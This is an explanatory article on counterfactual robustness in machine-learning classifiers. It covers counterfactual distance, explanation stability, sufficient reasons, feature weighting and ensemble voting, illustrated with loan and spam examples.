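# Counterfactual robustness and diversity: whether varied features, models or explanations make a classifier's decisions harder to flip

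## What counterfactual robustness means for decisions and for explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into approved and rejected, or scans into healthy and diseased. Most classifiers in use learn their rule from past examples, and the rule is often too complicated for anyone to read. An analyst can still test it by altering an input until the decision changes. A counterfactual is an input close to the original that gets a different decision. In the simplest sense, counterfactual robustness is the distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual. When that distance is large, small errors or manipulations cannot change the decision.

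The phrase also covers the reliability of explanations that people build from counterfactuals. A bank that turns an applicant down may tell her what higher salary would have brought approval. She has reason to expect that a nearly identical applicant hears nearly the same thing, and that the advice still works after the bank updates its model. Researchers have proposed diversity as a remedy on both fronts, on the thought that several different supports are harder to knock away than one. Whether that is true depends a good deal on which kind of robustness one has in mind. (Work on language models uses "counterfactual robustness" for a different matter, a model's ability to cope with false documents, as in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023).)

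### A loan applicant and a rule with two features

Suppose a bank looks at two features, yearly income and savings, both in thousands of euros, and approves a loan when

4 × income + 3 × savings ≥ 200.

An applicant earns 30 and has saved 15. Her score is 120 + 45 = 165, 35 points short of 200, so the bank rejects her. On a plot of income against savings, the points that score 200 form a straight line called the decision boundary, which separates approval from rejection. For classifiers with more than two classes, *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the boundary as the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score.

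Finding her nearest counterfactual requires a distance measure, and three are common. L2 distance is the straight-line length of the change. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one feature. L0 distance is the number of features changed.

For a linear rule like this one, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives closed formulas for the shortest distance to the boundary under L2 and L-infinity. Under L2, the shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle, so it runs in the direction of the weights (4, 3). Its length is the shortfall divided by the length of the weight vector, or 35 / √(16 + 9) = 7. Under L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so it is best to raise both features by the same amount. Raising both by a thousand euros adds 4 + 3 = 7 points, so each must rise by 35 / 7 = 5 thousand euros. Under L0, changing one feature is enough, either by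 raising income by 35 / 4 = 8.75 thousand euros or savings by 35 / 3 = 11.67 thousand euros.

| Distance | Income | Savings | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 35.60 | 19.20 | 7 |
| L-infinity | 35.00 | 20.00 | 5 |
| L0, income only | 38.75 | 15.00 | 1 feature |
| L0, savings only | 30.00 | 26.67 | 1 feature |

All four counterfactuals score 200. The L0 result is a tie, and L0 ignores the size of a change, so an income of 100 would also count as one changed feature. The L2 result depends on the units. If the bank recorded savings in hundreds of euros instead of thousands, the same formula would give about €8,700 more income and €65 more savings, although every applicant would get the same decision as before. Researchers therefore rescale the features first. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, for instance, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) divide each change by the feature's typical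 spread in the training data.

Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, state the general definition. For a classifier Cl, an input x and a distance measure d, the counterfactual distance is

cfd(x) = inf { d(x, x′) : Cl(x′) ≠ Cl(x) }.

The infimum, inf, is the greatest lower bound of the distances to inputs that receive a different decision. The definition uses it because there may be no closest such input. For example, the bank approves an applicant who scores exactly 200, but would reject her if her income fell by any amount. Her counterfactual distance is therefore 0, although no rejected input lies at distance 0 from her. Leofante and Potyka call an input with a different decision a strong counterfactual if its distance equals the infimum, and an ε-approximate counterfactual if its distance exceeds the infimum by at most ε.

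Neural networks have no such closed formula. The DeepFool algorithm replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current point, takes the step that would reach the approximate boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Its inventors acknowledge that this may miss the smallest change. A counterfactual found by search therefore gives only an upper bound on the counterfactual distance. A lower bound requires a proof, which is called a certificate when it covers one particular decision. The upper bound can be very loose. On a network that misread 1% of handwritten digits, DeepFool found label-changing perturbations that averaged 0.2 times the length of the image, treated as a vector of pixel values. Those from fast gradient sign, an older and quicker method, were about as long as the image, so using it alone would have made the network seem about five times as robust.

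### Three properties that share a name

Decision robustness is how large a change to the input a decision can survive, regardless of how the decision is explained. Counterfactual distance measures it, so the loan applicant's rejection has a decision robustness of 7 under L2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use "robustness" in this sense. They divide each distance by the size of its input and average the results to get a figure for a whole classifier.

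Explanation stability is a property of the procedure that selects which counterfactuals to report. The procedure is stable if nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical counterfactuals. Suppose the bank's software chooses at random between the two tied L0 counterfactuals. The applicant learns that she should earn €8,750 more. Her neighbour, who earns €10 more than she does and has the same savings, learns that he should save about €11,650 more. The two counterfactuals are roughly €14,600 apart in straight-line distance, though the two people are €10 apart and their decisions are equally robust.

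Leofante and Potyka make this precise by calling an explainer (ε, k)-robust if, for any two inputs that get the same decision and lie less than ε apart, the distance between their explanations is at most k times the distance between the inputs. When explanations are sets of counterfactuals, the distance between two sets is the average of two numbers. The first is the largest distance from any counterfactual in the first set to the closest one in the second, and the other is the same measure with the sets swapped. For the applicant and her neighbour, k would have to exceed 1,400. If the software had reported the L2 counterfactual instead, k = 1 would be enough, because moving a rejected applicant moves her nearest point on a straight boundary by at most the same distance. This can fail when the boundary is curved, and Leofante and Potyka prove that an explainer limited to one nearest counterfactual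 cannot always be stable.

Validity under model change is whether a counterfactual still obtains the new decision after the model is replaced. Suppose the bank retrains, and the new rule approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 55. The applicant's total is 45, so she is still rejected. Of the four counterfactuals in the table, the L-infinity one adds up to exactly 55 and the savings-only one to 56.67, so both still work. The L2 one falls short by 0.2 and the income-only one by 1.25. Her L2 counterfactual distance has barely changed, from 7 to 10 / √2 = 7.07, so the decision is about as robust as before, even though two of the four counterfactuals no longer work.

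Kostrzewa and Zięba treat this validity as the probability that a model drawn from some family of changed models still gives the favourable decision. This probability is defined only once the family is specified. In their experiments on small neural networks, slight random shifts of the parameters changed 0.95% of test predictions on average, and retraining on resampled data changed 4.9%. A counterfactual that remains valid after a slight parameter shift may well fail after retraining.

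A survey of the field by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, divides the literature by what changes:

- *Model changes*: the bank updates its model slightly, and the counterfactual should stay valid.
- *Model multiplicity*: several models do the same task about equally well, and a counterfactual for one should hold for others.
- *Noisy execution*: the applicant follows the advice only approximately, and should still get the loan.
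- *Input changes*: two applicants are similar, and so should be their counterfactuals.

The last heading is explanation stability. Model changes and model multiplicity both fall under validity under model change, since in either case a different model classifies the same counterfactual. Noisy execution falls under decision robustness, measured at the counterfactual instead of at the original input. A nearest counterfactual has almost no such robustness because it sits on the boundary. This is true of every counterfactual in the table, so an applicant who falls one euro short of her target is still rejected. Methods that protect against this have to place the counterfactual some way past the boundary, which usually makes it harder to reach.

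Research is spread unevenly across the four headings. Of the 35 methods in the survey's main table, 18 address model changes and only 5 address input changes. Jiang and colleagues cite a result that, for linear models, robustness to model changes and robustness to noisy execution are in general independent, so a method that achieves one may not achieve the other. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still organises its account of earlier work around the four headings.

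### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

Security researchers were computing nearest counterfactuals before anyone offered them as explanations. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought counterfactuals into the debate on explaining automated decisions, and they remarked that the smallest change that fools an image classifier is "a counterfactual by a different name". Both come out of the same minimisation. One looks for an input x′ that makes

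d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

as small as possible, where the first term penalises distance from the original, the second penalises any gap between the classifier's output f(x′) and the desired output y, and λ sets the balance between them.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, illustrates the two uses with a loan application. An applicant might learn that she would have got the credit with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. She might also discover that she could have got it by claiming two more pets than she owns. Both small changes reverse the decision, but the first is a change in her circumstances, while the second is a lie on the form that the bank is unlikely to check.

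Researchers disagree about whether, and how, counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues pointed to the distance measure and to realism. In their account, adversarial methods tend to make tiny changes to many features, and the resulting images often lie just outside the range of real ones, whereas a useful explanation changes a few features and describes a possible case. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ in what the features mean to a person. For example, an applicant can make sense of "higher salary" but not of a list of altered pixel values.

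Freiesleben thinks it goes too far to treat counterfactuals and adversarial examples as equivalent. His example is an image classifier that is never wrong. It still has counterfactuals, since some picture of a 9 is closest to a given picture of a 3, but it has no adversarial examples. On his account, an adversarial example must therefore be an input that the classifier gets wrong and that lies within some tolerance of the original. A counterfactual may be classified rightly or wrongly, but it must be as close to the original as possible. Otherwise it may include unnecessary changes, such as a change of gender alongside the rise in salary that actually changed the decision, and the applicant would mistake the unnecessary change for a cause.

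The argument is sound where a true label exists. That is less clear in lending, where the true label is presumably whether the applicant would repay, which nobody knows on the day of the decision. Freiesleben grants that some inputs have no true label. Perhaps for this reason, the older criterion is still in use. *Counterfactual Training* (2026), which proposes training on counterfactuals, treats a counterfactual as adversarial when the change is small enough, rather than applying his test. In practice, methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples overlap heavily anyway. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods of each kind are equivalent, and derived upper limits on how much their outputs can differ when those conditions don't hold.

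Measuring decision robustness doesn't require settling any of this, since the distance is the same under either name. The distinction does matter for judging whether a long distance is desirable. The rejected applicant wants a short one. Recourse, meaning the steps a person can take to obtain a better decision, is realistic for her at €8,750 of extra income but would not be at €87,500. A defender worried about false statements or doctored images wants a long distance. These interests conflict when honest and dishonest changes affect the same features, because the rule uses only the numbers on the form. *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations* (2023) found that recourse required larger changes under classifiers trained to resist attack. Some of the conflict is avoidable. A bank that drops the number of pets from its rule closes that route to fraud without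 making honest recourse harder. Once the applicant has the loan, she too would like the decision to be hard to overturn.

### What counterfactual distance leaves out

Counterfactual distance measures the worst case, because it is the size of the smallest change, in any direction, that reverses a decision. Sensor noise, typing errors and rounding don't necessarily change an input in that direction. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that the distance can therefore rank decisions incorrectly by their robustness to such changes. They prefer to measure the probability that a decision stays the same. Their method is to model the perturbations likely to occur for each input, draw thousands of samples from that model, and count how often the decision is unchanged.

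A curved decision boundary can make one input easier to flip than another that is equally far from its nearest counterfactual. Scher and Trügler illustrate this with two inputs subject to the same noise. The boundary bends around one of them, so more of its likely perturbations land on the other side. They also work out the mathematics for a rule with a corner, and a loan rule can have the same shape. Suppose a bank approves only applicants with an income above 30 and savings above 10, and its records of both contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. One applicant has an income of 32 and savings of 40; another has an income of 32 and savings of 12. Both are at distance 2 from rejection. Only an error in income can flip the first applicant's decision, and the chance of that is about 16%. An error in either figure can flip the second applicant's decision,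 which raises the chance to about 29%.

A straight boundary removes that problem, but perturbations may still be likelier in some directions than in others. This depends on how errors are distributed around one input, not on how densely the training data cover the region. Under the original rule, an approved applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25 scores 235, which puts her at a distance of 7 from the boundary, as far inside it as the first applicant was outside. Suppose the errors in each figure have a standard deviation of 5. If they arise because a clerk books money under the wrong heading, one figure rises as the other falls, and the score moves by only 4 − 3 = 1 point per thousand euros, so rejection is practically impossible. If they arise from a wrong exchange rate that shifts both figures by the same amount, the score moves by 7 points per thousand, and about 16% of such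 errors would lead to her rejection, even though her distance from the boundary is the same.

Scher and Trügler point out that adjusting the measure to use the likelihood of a perturbation at the nearest counterfactual handles uneven noise but fails for curved boundaries, because two inputs can have equally likely nearest counterfactuals and still differ in their risk of being classified differently after a perturbation.

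Scher and Trügler also compared the two measures on trained classifiers. On two standard datasets, one of iris flowers and one of radar readings, the measures' rankings of the inputs partly differed. This is suggestive at most, because they had to assume what the noise looked like. A third test gives stronger evidence. It used a neural network that predicts poor visibility at Graz airport from ten weather variables. The weather archive supplies ten alternative versions of every hour's values, so the uncertainty was known and differed from hour to hour. The test showed two things that distances computed with DeepFool could not have shown: for many hours the prediction was almost certain to stay the same despite this uncertainty, and there was no hour when it was more likely than not to flip.

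Estimating the probability that a decision flips requires an expert to model the errors for each application, and the sampling breaks down when there are many features. Counterfactual distance requires no model of the noise, and its guarantee holds whatever the noise turns out to be. That probably explains why most work on diversity relies on this distance or on bounds for it. A distance that is large compared with the likely errors is reassuring about accidents as well as attacks. A short distance shows that an adversary could reverse the decision, but not how likely accidental errors are to do so.

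### Where diversity can enter

Using varied features can make one decision harder to flip and the opposite decision easier. If a bank approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, an applicant who has both will still be approved if one figure is wrong. The same rule makes rejections easier to reverse, since a rejected applicant needs to meet only one of the conditions. Any claim that varied features protect a decision therefore has to specify which decision they protect.

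Diversity can also come from using different models. An ensemble is a classifier that combines the outputs of several models, its members, by voting or averaging. If the members have different decision boundaries, a change that flips one member's decision may not flip the ensemble's, but combining them adds little if they share a weakness. The hoped-for gain is mainly in decision robustness, though a counterfactual that works for many different models is also more likely to remain valid after retraining.

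Finally, the explanation itself can be diverse, when the bank reports several counterfactuals instead of one. Wachter and colleagues recommended this at the outset for reasons unrelated to robustness, because a single counterfactual may depend on something the applicant cannot change, while another, slightly further off, involves something she can. Reporting more counterfactuals doesn't change the classifier, so it doesn't affect decision robustness, and any benefit must be to stability or validity. The loan example shows a small benefit to validity. If the applicant had heard only about income, the advice would have been useless after the retraining. If she had also heard about savings, she would still have had a route to the loan, provided she could put aside €11,667 and had happened to choose that route.

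## Proofs about features: when a decision rests on several separate reasons

If a rule approves applicants who have either a high income or large savings, an applicant with both has two separate reasons for approval. Few trained classifiers follow a rule this simple, so researchers in formal explanation, who prove facts about a classifier instead of sampling its behaviour, have defined exactly what counts as a reason for a decision. Their definitions make it possible to prove how many features must change before the decision changes.

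### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, distinguish two questions about a decision. The answer to "why?" is a sufficient reason, a set of features whose present values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. The answer to "why not the other decision?" is a contrastive explanation, a set of features that can reverse the decision if their values may change freely while the rest stay put. For a classifier Cl and an input v, a set S is sufficient if

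Cl(x) = Cl(v) for every x that agrees with v on all features in S,

and a set C is contrastive if

Cl(x) ≠ Cl(v) for some x that agrees with v on all features outside C.

Both definitions also require that the set contain no unnecessary features, but it need not be the smallest possible set. The same decision may have one sufficient reason with two features and another with five.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021) give a small example in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*. A decision list is a series of rules tried in order until one applies. In their list, the first rule returns no if x1 and x2 are both 1, the second returns yes if x3 is not 1, and the third returns no in all remaining cases. Every feature of the input is 1, so the result is no. One sufficient reason is {x1, x2}. The other is {x3}, because only the second rule returns yes, and it cannot apply while x3 is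 1. Reversing the decision requires changing x3 and either x1 or x2, so the contrastive explanations are {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}.

Each sufficient reason in this example shares a feature with each contrastive explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this always happens. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element of each set, and it is minimal if removing any of its elements would leave it with no element from at least one set. They prove that the sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Their proof uses a result that Reiter proved in the 1980s about diagnosing faults in systems.

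If a set of features has none in common with some contrastive explanation, fixing the set leaves every feature in that explanation free to change, so the decision can flip and the set is not sufficient. If the set contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, it is sufficient. Any input with a different decision must differ from the original on all the features of at least one contrastive explanation, and therefore on at least one feature in the set, so the decision cannot flip while the set is fixed. The other half of the theorem follows in the same way. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) extends the duality to finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols.

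Finding these sets can be hard. For decision lists, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) directly links the search for small sufficient reasons to the hitting-set problem, another standard hard problem. In practice, though, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva could usually list every explanation on decision lists of realistic size.

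### How many features must change

Suppose a decision has m sufficient reasons and no two of them share a feature. Flipping the decision requires breaking all m reasons, since any reason left intact would guarantee the old decision. Changing one feature breaks at most one reason, so the L0 counterfactual distance, the smallest number of features that must change to flip the decision, is at least m.

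The condition about sharing is necessary. *ExplAIner* (2026), which introduces a language for querying classifiers about their decisions, gives an example in which the input (1, 1, 1, 1) has two sufficient reasons, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4}. Both contain x1, so changing x1 alone reverses the decision.

The exact L0 distance is the size of the smallest contrastive explanation. By the duality, this is the smallest number of features needed to include at least one from every sufficient reason. A few Boolean rules, whose features are all 0 or 1, show how this number compares with the number of separate reasons.

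| Rule | Input | Sufficient reasons | Most reasons with no feature in common | Changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 | (1, 1) | {x1, x2} | 1 | 1 |
| (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | {x1, x2}, {x3, x4} | 2 | 2 |
| Majority of three | (1, 1, 1) | {x1, x2}, {x1, x3}, {x2, x3} | 1 | 2 |
| x1 or … or xk | all 1 | {x1}, …, {xk} | k | k |
| x1 or … or xk | all 0 | {x1, …, xk} | 1 | 1 |

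Flipping the second rule's output at (1, 1, 1, 1) takes two changes, one in each pair. At (1, 0, 1, 1) the output is also yes, but only the reason {x3, x4} is left, so one change is enough. This kind of protection can therefore differ between decisions made by the same rule.

The majority vote shows that separate reasons are sufficient for protection but not necessary. Any two of its sufficient reasons overlap, yet no single change reverses the decision. With more features, the vote can withstand more changes even though its reasons still overlap. If there are 101 features and all are ones, the decision withstands any 50 changes.

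A decision whose reasons are all short can be robust only if many of them share no features with one another. If the largest set of non-overlapping reasons contains m reasons, each with at most s features, then the L0 distance is at least m and at most m × s. The upper limit holds because every other reason shares a feature with one of these m; otherwise it could be added to the set. The features in the m reasons therefore include at least one from every reason, and freeing all of them is enough to reverse the decision. The majority of three reaches the upper limit, with m = 1 and s = 2.

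The last two rows of the table concern the same rule, under which it takes k changes to lose approval but only one to gain it. A bank can change these numbers by approving anyone who meets at least j of k conditions. Someone who meets all of them then loses approval after k − j + 1 changes, and someone who meets none gains it after j, so the two numbers always add up to k + 1.

No rule can exceed that total. Suppose two inputs differ in k features and get different decisions, and that the first decision withstands any a − 1 changes and the second any b − 1. If (a − 1) + (b − 1) were at least k, some input could be reached from the first with at most a − 1 changes and from the second with at most b − 1, so it would have to get both decisions, which is impossible. So a + b is at most k + 1, and once a rule reaches that limit, it can protect one decision more only by protecting the other less.

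### Reasons in trained classifiers

Ordinary training does not seem to produce separate reasons often. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, computed sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations for 3,755 decisions on 21 public datasets, once with ensembles of decision trees and once with small neural networks. For both kinds of model, the median contrastive explanation contained one feature, so changing a single feature could reverse at least half of the decisions. Such a feature belongs to every sufficient reason, which means those decisions had no two separate reasons. The sufficient reasons were still long, with a median of 8 features for the tree ensembles and 15 for the networks, so a decision can depend on many features and still be reversed by changing one of them.

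For these figures, the feature could take any value in its range, so the change that reversed the decision may have been large. The models were also trained only for accuracy, with nothing to encourage separate reasons. One way to encourage them is to train the members of an ensemble on disjoint sets of features.

A contrastive explanation lists features that can reverse a decision, but not the values they should take or which other features must stay the same. In the same paper, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva refine the duality by adding a witness, which is an input that gets the new decision, and a support, which is a set of features that must keep their old values. All other features can then vary without undoing the reversal. Their example is the rule "(x1 and x2) or x3", which gives no at (1, 0, 0). Setting x2 to 1 reverses the decision if x1 stays at 1, whatever the value of x3.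 Setting x3 to 1 reverses it whatever the values of x1 and x2.

They prove that these richer explanations involve exactly the same minimal sets of changed features as contrastive ones, so the bound on separate reasons is unaffected. The richer explanations also show how secure the new decision is. On average, 58.3% of the features could vary freely after the reversal in the tree ensembles, compared with only 17.4% in the networks.

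A contrastive explanation contains no unnecessary features, so restoring any one of the changed features to its old value brings back the old decision. For example, if an applicant needs to meet five more conditions to get a loan and meets exactly those five, she will lose the loan if she then fails any one of them.

### Changes of limited size

L0 distance counts how many features change, so a rounding error counts as much as a tenfold increase. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, address this by considering only inputs within a chosen distance ε of the original, measured by L2, L-infinity or another standard distance. They prove that the duality still holds. The bound also still holds, so if m reasons with no common feature each guarantee the decision within ε, any reversal within ε changes at least m features.

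Whether the reasons are separate can now depend on ε. Under the earlier rule that approves a loan when 4 × income + 3 × savings reaches 200, an applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 25 scores 235. If each figure can be off by at most 8 thousand euros, an error in income alone leaves her with at least 203 points, and an error in savings alone with at least 211. Each figure is therefore a sufficient reason on its own, and only errors in both can lead to rejection. If each figure can be off by 12 thousand, an error in either one can lead to rejection, so the only sufficient reason contains both figures.

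Huang and Marques-Silva remark that the number of sufficient reasons never falls as ε grows. The loan example contradicts this, and so does a two-feature example in their own paper. In that example, reversing the decision with small changes requires changing both features, but with larger changes one feature is enough, so the count again drops from two reasons to one. A claim that a decision has several independent reasons is incomplete unless it states how large a change they are meant to withstand.

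### Averaging many features

Many classifiers add up a large number of weak signals. In the simplest case, the score is the average of k features. Suppose each feature has the positive value u, and the decision flips when the score falls to zero.

Under L-infinity, lowering every feature by u brings the average to zero, and nothing smaller will do. The distance is u however many features there are. Under L2, the shortest path also lowers all the features equally, and k changes of size u have a straight-line length of √(k × u²) = u√k. Under L0, one feature would be enough if it could fall by k × u. If no feature can move by more than b, each change takes at most b off the sum of the features. The sum has to fall by k × u, so the number of features that must change is k × u / b, rounded up. (If b is smaller than u, even changing them all is not enough.) With u = 1 and b = 4, the results are:

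| Features averaged | L-infinity distance | L2 distance | Features that must change, each by at most 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The sixteen-feature score takes four times as much work to attack if the attacker can falsify only a few entries, but it is no harder to attack for someone who can shift every feature slightly, as with the pixels of an image. The gain under L2 is partly a matter of scale, because the input vector also has length u√k. The ratio of distance to input size, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use to compare classifiers, is therefore 1 in both rows.

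The average's protection against a few falsified entries does not come from separate reasons, because its reasons overlap heavily. With b = 4, any 13 of the 16 features make up a sufficient reason, since the other three can lower a sum of 16 by at most 12. Any two such sets share at least ten features. Even so, as with the majority vote, no small group of features contains at least one from every reason.

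The L2 distance of 4 depends on the weights being equal. If one of the sixteen features has half the total weight and the other fifteen share the rest equally, the score and the L-infinity distance are both still 1, but the L2 distance drops to 1.94. Lowering the heavy feature by 2 is then enough to flip the decision.

### Teaching a classifier to spread its weight

Learning algorithms don't necessarily produce equal weights, since some features predict better than others in the training data. Wolf and Martin (2005), in *Regularization Through Feature Knock Out*, trained classifiers on extra, partly corrupted copies of the data. The resulting classifiers contained redundancy, which they noted is in tension with the usual preference for the simplest rule.

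Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, made the worst case explicit. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns to rely on the word "hurricane", which may be a strong sign of spam one season and absent the next. They treat training as a game in which an opponent deletes up to K features from each example by setting them to zero. For a linear classifier with weights w and an example x labelled y = +1 or −1, the opponent's best move is to delete the K features with the largest values of y × wj × xj, the ones that contribute most to the right answer. If s is the total of those contributions, the loss on that example is

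max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + s).

Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on the squared length of w. A classifier that relies heavily on one feature has a large s, which increases its loss. The problem remains a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently, though it has many more variables than ordinary training.

In an artificial test with 20 features, one much more informative than the rest, they deleted the informative feature from a growing share of test cases. The error of a support vector machine, the standard linear method of the time, rose steadily, while the new method's error stayed roughly constant. The new method also lost less accuracy on handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit and up to 150 of 784 pixels deleted. But these deletions were random, so the test didn't measure the worst case that the method is designed for. Both methods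 were also tuned on data with the same amount of deletion as the test data, so the amount of damage was roughly known in advance.

The spam results are mixed. On a public dataset with 57 word features, the new method did better even when no features were missing. On emails from one author's mailbox, with 185 features, its advantage lasted until about 20 were removed, after which both methods did no better than always guessing the more common class. Spammers can also add innocent words as well as delete words, and a guarantee against losing features does not cover additions.

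Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, objected that the penalty on squared length still lets a learner put a large weight on one feature and compensate with small weights elsewhere. If one feature equaled the label in the training data, nearly all the weight would go to it. They limited the size of the largest weight instead and reported considerably better results than the earlier method. Kolcz and Teo (2009) presented *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* at a conference on spam. Evenly spread weights are appealing in spam filtering because they force a spammer to alter more words. *Multiple Classifier Systems under Attack* (2010) examined whether averaging linear models trained on random samples of the data or random subsets of the features would also even out the weights.

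Whether even weights are the right goal depends on the attack. For the rejected loan applicant, the smallest change to a single feature was her shortfall divided by the largest weight, while the L-infinity distance was the shortfall divided by the sum of the weights. Keeping the largest weight small therefore helps against large changes to a few features, while keeping the sum small helps against slight changes to all of them. But a penalty on the sum tends to push many weights to zero instead of spreading them evenly. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* likewise reports that the right penalty for a linear classifier depends on the kind of attack.

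### Features with a common cause

All of these counts treat features as changing separately, but several features often depend on the same thing. Dekel and Shamir describe a medical classifier whose blood-test results all turn to noise when one sample is contaminated, and a fingerprint lock that loses every measurement under one greasy smudge. Their own method counts the opponent's damage one feature at a time, so a smudge that covers fifty equally important measurements counts as fifty times the damage of a single failure, even though all fifty losses have one cause.

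One forged document can change several features at once. Suppose a bank uses the rule "(x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)" and an applicant satisfies all four conditions. If her payslip supplies x1 and x3, a false payslip is enough to overturn the approval, even though the two sufficient reasons share no feature. If the payslip supplies x1 and x2 and a bank statement supplies x3 and x4, both documents have to be false. The bound holds for causes as well as features, provided no single cause affects two of the reasons. Checking this requires knowing where the data come from, which the classifier does not contain.

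Correlation also limits what averaging can do against accidental errors. Suppose each of k features has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k).

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as k grows. Otherwise, the variance never falls below σ² × ρ. For u = 1 and σ = 1, a decision based on one feature flips with a probability of about 16%. Averaging sixteen features with independent errors reduces this to 0.003%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, sixteen features reduce it only to 8.5%, and adding more features with the same correlation would never bring it below 7.8%.

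## Proofs about models: when a vote is harder to flip than its members

An ensemble, like a score that averages several features, gains most when its parts fail separately. Proofs about ensembles differ mainly in what they assume about joint failures, and that assumption largely determines whether a proof applies to deliberate attacks or only to accidental errors.

### Members that fail independently

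Suppose five models vote on an input, and a perturbation fools each of them with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if the perturbation fools at least three, which has probability

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163.

The vote fails about half as often as one member. If the perturbation fools each member with probability 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.683, so the vote fails more often than one member. Adding members moves the vote's failure probability towards 0 when the members' failure rate is below one half and towards 1 when it is above.

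Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, state this as a theorem. A Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best. They take an odd number k of models from such a set and assume that a perturbation fools each with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the failures are independent, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

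(2 × √(p × (1 − p)))^k.

For p = 0.3 this gives 65% with five members, far above the true 16.3%, but only 0.015% with 101 members.

A second theorem allows the failures to be correlated. If no two members' failures have a correlation above ρ in absolute value, the probability of a wrong majority is at most

V / (V + k × (½ − p)²), where V = p × (1 − p) × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

With correlation, this bound no longer shrinks to zero as the ensemble grows. For p = 0.3, it approaches 34% when ρ is 0.1 and 72% when ρ is 0.5. Both figures are higher than the 30% failure rate of a single member, so the theorem doesn't show that voting helps in these cases. For a very large ensemble with p = 0.3, it shows a benefit only if ρ is below about 0.08.

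The bound is cautious, but correlated failures can make a vote worse than its members. Suppose again that each of five members fails on 30% of inputs, an average of 1.5 failures per input. If every input with any failures has exactly three, the majority is wrong on half of all inputs. With the same individual failure rates, the majority is never wrong if no input has more than two failures.

### An attacker who targets the whole vote

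Both theorems deal with how often each member fails under one fixed rule for perturbing inputs. An adaptive attacker, who has full knowledge of the defence, chooses the perturbation after examining all the members and searches for inputs where three of the five fail together.

An attacker who can try several perturbations removes most of the benefit of independence. Suppose the attacker has 20 candidate perturbations, and each fools each member with probability 0.3, independently across members and candidates. Any one candidate flips the vote with probability 0.163, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 97%. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) makes a related objection to older research on ensembles, which tested measures of diversity on ordinary inputs and assumed that inputs were independent draws from one distribution, an assumption that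 doesn't hold for an attacker's inputs.

Limiting how many members an attacker can corrupt can avoid the independence assumption. Changing one member's answer narrows the winning class's lead by at most two votes, because the winner loses at most one vote and a rival gains at most one. If an attacker can corrupt at most c members, a lead of more than 2c votes is therefore safe. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (2019) uses such a limit to bound a vote's error rate, and certified ensembles apply similar counting to individual decisions.

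*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition under which classifiers can be weighted so that their vote is correct on every training example under every permitted attack. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the attacker chooses a probability distribution over attacked examples and the defender looks for one classifier that does well against it. For two classes, the condition is that for every such distribution, some available classifier does at least slightly better than a coin toss, meaning it is right with probability at least (1 + τ)/2 for a fixed positive number τ.

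A vote can be robust even when no member is robust by itself. Suppose an input has three possible perturbations, and each fools a different one of three classifiers. Whatever probabilities the attacker assigns, one perturbation has probability at most one third, so the classifier it fools is right at least two thirds of the time. The condition therefore holds, and an equal vote is correct by two to one under every perturbation. Now suppose each perturbation fools a different pair. An attacker who picks one at random leaves each classifier right only a third of the time, and no weighted vote is correct under all three perturbations. No perturbation fools all three classifiers, so a vote can be unsafe even when its members never all fail together.

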